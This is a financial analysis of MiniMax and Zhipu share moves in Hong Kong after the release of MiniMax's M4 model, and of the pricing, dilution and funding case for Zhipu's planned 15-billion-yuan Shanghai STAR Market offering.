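Both stocks rose in early December. On 3 December MiniMax gained more than 19% and Zhipu just over 3%, while the Hang Seng slipped 0.56%, according to 马 (2026), in *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*. The next morning MiniMax was up as much as 48% and Zhipu 20%. By the afternoon both had lost most of these gains, and MiniMax closed about a fifth below its morning high. It still ended the day up just over 17%, according to 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%* (2026), while Zhipu ended up just over 2%, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*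 (2026).

M4, the new MiniMax flagship model that the press credits for the rise, can explain the gain on 4 December but not the 19% gain on the 3rd, unless some investors knew or guessed that it was coming. *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (中国基金报, China Fund News, 2026) reports that MiniMax released M4 late in the evening of 3 December. Hong Kong had stopped trading hours earlier. Investors did have a hint, because MiniMax had announced on 22 November that an unnamed internal model had found previously unknown flaws in several encryption methods.

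M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. According to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), it ranked first among open models in several tests of software engineering and web development. MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips, but has adapted it to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a chip from Alibaba's T-Head. This adaptation drew the most attention from investors, who had worried about the company's supply of computing power.

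In a test at the same speed for each user, M4 on the Huawei chip produced about three times as much text per chip as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The GB300 has twice the memory and nearly eight times the computing power of the Huawei chip. Because the test compared different models as well as different chips, the result is stronger evidence of M4's efficient design than of Huawei's hardware. If the result holds up in daily use, MiniMax could spend less on serving customers and improve its thin margin, which is where it most needs help.

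Investors probably liked M4's prices too. It costs five times as much as M3.1 Flash for input and output, and about 19% more than M3 did at its highest price. MiniMax's shares had fallen in October in response to a cheap model, but they rose in December in response to the more expensive M4. Zhipu's shares had also risen in February, when it released GLM-5 and raised its subscription price.

MiniMax's shares needed to rise 89% from their low of HK$87.40 to return to the offer price of HK$165. The gains of 3 and 4 December compound to about 39%, which would lift the shares from that low to about HK$122. Including a 20% rise for 27 November would bring them to about HK$146, so the three best days alone were not enough to put the January buyers back in profit.

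## The size and price of Zhipu's planned Shanghai offering

Zhipu plans to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai by selling new shares that would make up between 2% and 8% of the company after the sale. Less than 3% would have been enough at the Hong Kong share price on 1 June, when the board approved the plan, but even 8% would have raised too little at the price in early December.

Of the 15 billion yuan, 12 billion is for the general-purpose base models behind the GLM series. Another 2 billion is for the online platform through which customers use the models, and 1 billion is for working capital. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, existing shareholders are not expected to sell in the offering, so the money would go to the company.

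The 15 billion yuan in Zhipu's announcement is the cost of the projects, though the press often treats it as a limit or a target for the offering. If the offering raises more, Zhipu will spend the surplus on its main business, and if it raises less, Zhipu will cover the shortfall with its own cash or bank loans. This explains why Wu and Singh's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* said the company had not disclosed how much it would raise, while Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported a plan to raise 15 billion yuan.

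The shareholders' approval of 22 June 2026 and the board's authority to carry out the plan both last 12 months, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's meeting notice, *2025年年度股東會通告* (2026). Within those limits, the board can set the number of shares, the price and the date, and can move money between the three projects without another vote.

### The price Zhipu needs

The June plan allows for 9,098,838 to 38,768,964 new A shares. The price needed to pay for the projects is:

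Price needed = money sought ÷ shares sold

Maximum number of shares: 15 billion ÷ 38,768,964 = 387 yuan

Minimum number of shares: 15 billion ÷ 9,098,838 = 1,649 yuan

Both prices would have to be slightly higher, because Zhipu wants to have 15 billion yuan left after paying the costs of the offering.

To compare these prices with the H shares, the calculations below convert HK$1 to 0.856 yuan, the rate used for Zhipu's September convertible bonds. The bonds' terms appear in its monthly share return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). At that rate, Zhipu needs HK$452 a share if it sells the maximum number of shares and HK$1,926 if it sells the minimum. The East Money account 国际投行研究报告 also calculated a price of 387 yuan, but used an outdated exchange rate to convert it to HK$423. It therefore overstated how far the H-share price on 2 October was above the price needed, giving 48% instead of about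 39%.

| Date | H-share price | Price in yuan | Shares needed to raise 15 billion yuan at that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | About HK$1,460 | 1,250 | 12.0 million |
| 22 June | HK$2,980 (morning high) | 2,551 | 5.9 million |
| 16 October | About HK$524 | 449 | 33.4 million |
| 7 December | About HK$344 | 294 | 51.0 million |
| 8 December | HK$395.20 (late morning) | 338 | 44.3 million |

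The price for 1 June is an estimate based on the $83 billion market value that Wu and Singh reported. The last two rows come from Yicai's *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026), which gives the price on 8 December after a 15% rise.

If Zhipu had sold the plan's minimum number of shares at the highest price on the morning of the shareholders' vote, it would have raised 23 billion yuan, more than one and a half times the cost of all three projects. At the Hong Kong price on 7 December, selling the maximum number in the June plan would have raised only 11.4 billion yuan.

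The maximum number of new shares may have increased since June, because Zhipu defined its limits as percentages and the share numbers assume no other change in the company's share count. The Hong Kong placings have since increased that count from 445.8 million to 487.6 million, so 8% of the enlarged company is now about 42.4 million new shares. With that many shares, the price needed falls to 354 yuan (HK$413). If regulators hold Zhipu to the June share number, the price needed remains HK$452.

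Zhipu can also give its underwriters an over-allotment option for up to 15% more shares, which would bring the largest possible offering to exactly a tenth of the company's existing shares. To raise 15 billion yuan at the Hong Kong price, Zhipu would therefore have to be worth at least 150 billion yuan, or about HK$175 billion. It was worth about HK$168 billion on 7 December and HK$193 billion the next morning. But underwriters normally take up the extra shares only if the price holds up after trading begins, so Zhipu cannot count on that money.

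### Dilution at the maximum

If Zhipu sells the full 8%, each existing holder's stake shrinks by 8%, so a 1% stake becomes 0.92%. The table applies this reduction to the June and November share counts, on the assumption that the founders' group neither bought nor sold shares between those months.

| Holder | June, before | June, after selling 8% | November, before | November, after selling 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
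| Founders' group | 29.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Other H shareholders | 47.4% | 43.6% | 51.9% | 47.7% |
| Other holders of unlisted shares | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| Buyers of new A shares | | 8.0% | | 8.0% |

The two Hong Kong placings have already diluted the founders slightly more than the largest Shanghai offering would. The placings raised about 40 billion yuan, whereas 8% of the company was worth about 12.5 billion yuan at the 7 December share price. The Shanghai offering is now a much worse deal for existing shareholders than it looked in June.

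### How Zhipu would set the price

STAR Market offer prices are normally set through a bidding process called preliminary inquiry. Fund managers, insurers and other registered institutions state how many shares they want and at what price. The underwriter discards a small portion of the highest bids, which discourages institutions from bidding unrealistically high to secure an allocation. The company and the underwriter then choose a price based on the remaining bids, and must warn investors if it exceeds certain averages of those bids.

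Strategic investors, such as large companies and state funds, agree beforehand to buy shares at the final offer price, whatever it is, and cannot sell them for at least a year.

The terms that Zhipu's shareholders approved contain no formula linking the A-share price to the H-share price, but the Hong Kong price would still influence the bids. A fund that can use Stock Connect has little reason to pay 450 yuan in Shanghai for a share that costs 294 yuan in Hong Kong, unless it expects to resell at a higher price. A fund that can buy only A shares may bid more, so the offer price would depend partly on how much of the bidding comes from each kind of fund.

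SMIC's offering shows that a company's Hong Kong share price does not determine the price of its Shanghai shares. The chipmaker sold its Shanghai shares at 27.46 yuan in July 2020, and they closed at 82.92 yuan on their first day of trading, about three times as much. Its Hong Kong shares fell by about a quarter on the same day.

Zhipu's A shares could behave similarly because few would trade at first. Until the lock-ups on its converted unlisted shares ended, at most the new shares, minus any held by strategic investors, could trade in Shanghai. At the minimum offering size, that would be less than 2% of the company, an even smaller float than Zhipu had in Hong Kong in January.

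The bidding is probably still months away, and the H-share price at that time is the one that matters. By then Zhipu's early investors will almost certainly be free to sell their H shares, so the December price is only a rough guide to the price the funds will see when they bid.

### Selling above or below the Hong Kong price

The amount Zhipu raises depends on the premium or discount in the offer price:

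Money raised = shares sold × H-share price in yuan × (1 + premium)

A discount counts as a negative premium. The table uses 42.4 million shares and the H-share price of 7 December.

| Offer price compared with the H-share price | Offer price | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% discount | 235 yuan | 10.0 billion yuan |
| Same price | 294 yuan | 12.5 billion yuan |
| 25% premium | 368 yuan | 15.6 billion yuan |
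| 50% premium | 441 yuan | 18.7 billion yuan |

On 7 December, Zhipu needed to price its Shanghai shares about 20% above its Hong Kong shares to pay for its projects in full. After the Hong Kong shares rose the next morning, it needed a premium of only 5%. In mid-October, it could have sold the same number of shares at a 21% discount and still raised 15 billion yuan.

The offering price matters less to existing shareholders than to the company. In theory, selling 8% of Zhipu at a 20% discount costs them 8% × 20%, or 1.6% of the value of their shares, and a 25% premium earns them 2%. Zhipu's share price normally moves by much more than that. A low price would mainly reduce the money Zhipu raises, and a 20% discount would leave it a third short.

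### Whether Zhipu still needs the money

Zhipu planned its Shanghai offering before its Hong Kong share and bond sales in July and September. Those sales raised about 60 billion yuan, four times the cost of the Shanghai projects. About 20.1 billion yuan came from convertible bonds, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026).

The Hong Kong deals also fund much of the same work. The September deal was for next-generation GLM models (TechNode, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*, 2026), and four-fifths of the Shanghai money is also for base models. A reviewer at the exchange could reasonably ask which model the 12 billion yuan is for and why Zhipu has not already paid for that model.

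On 16 September, Zhipu's managers told investors that a shortage of computing power was no longer a major constraint on short-term sales growth, Yicai Global reported, and raised their forecast of annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. At the 24.6% margin that Zhipu's online business earned in the first half of the year, $3 billion would produce a gross profit of about 5 billion yuan a year. Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan on research in that half-year. Recurring revenue is a projection, and Zhipu will surely spend more on research, but its sales could cover far more of that spending than they did in June.

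Zhipu's best argument for raising more money is that a third of its new Hong Kong money, which came from the September bonds, is in effect a short-term loan. The bonds fall due in 2027, and their holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, more than twice the price on 8 December. Unless the shares recover to that level, Zhipu will probably have to repay 20.1 billion yuan, more than it wants to raise in Shanghai.

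The Shanghai plan does not list bond repayment as a use of the proceeds, but the offering could help with it indirectly. Zhipu may start the projects with its own cash and reimburse itself from the proceeds, which would free that cash to repay bondholders. Reviewers might object that mainland investors would then be helping to repay investors abroad.

Zhipu can also cite how quickly it spends as a reason to raise more money. In June, Bamboo Works noted that HK$2.84 billion from the January listing was still unspent on 29 May, and concluded that competition and long-term planning mattered more to the Shanghai plan than an immediate need for cash. By 30 June, Zhipu had used almost nine-tenths of that money, leaving HK$308 million, although part of the drop may reflect which bank accounts it used to pay its bills.

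Even so, Zhipu would have about 45 billion yuan after adding the money raised in Hong Kong to its June cash and subtracting the bond repayment. That would last five years at the rate Zhipu spent in the first half of 2026, or until early 2029 at twice that rate. Spending would have to quadruple for the money to run out in 2027. That is possible given how fast AI models are growing, but Zhipu would have to show reviewers a budget that makes it likely.

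The company's other arguments support a listing better than they support raising 15 billion yuan. In its announcement, it called the offering "a significant strategic initiative" in response to national development strategies and said that the money would increase its influence in AI. That may persuade regulators who want leading AI developers listed on the mainland. 배 reports a view among investors that Zhipu wants to raise its value by using both markets, but this is a benefit to shareholders rather than a use for the money.

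Zhipu could avoid much of the difficulty by raising less money. Selling the minimum 2% at the Hong Kong share price of 7 December would raise about 2.9 billion yuan, almost exactly the amount needed for the online platform and working capital. Zhipu could then pay for the base models with the money it raised in Hong Kong, and mainland investors could still buy its shares in Shanghai.

### MiniMax has no terms to compare

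MiniMax announced no amount, price or timetable in May, and it has not put any terms to its shareholders since.

The fall in MiniMax's share price has reduced how much an offering could raise. Selling new shares equal to 8% of the enlarged company would have raised about 20 billion yuan at the Hong Kong price on 29 May, but about 2.3 billion at the low on 25 November.
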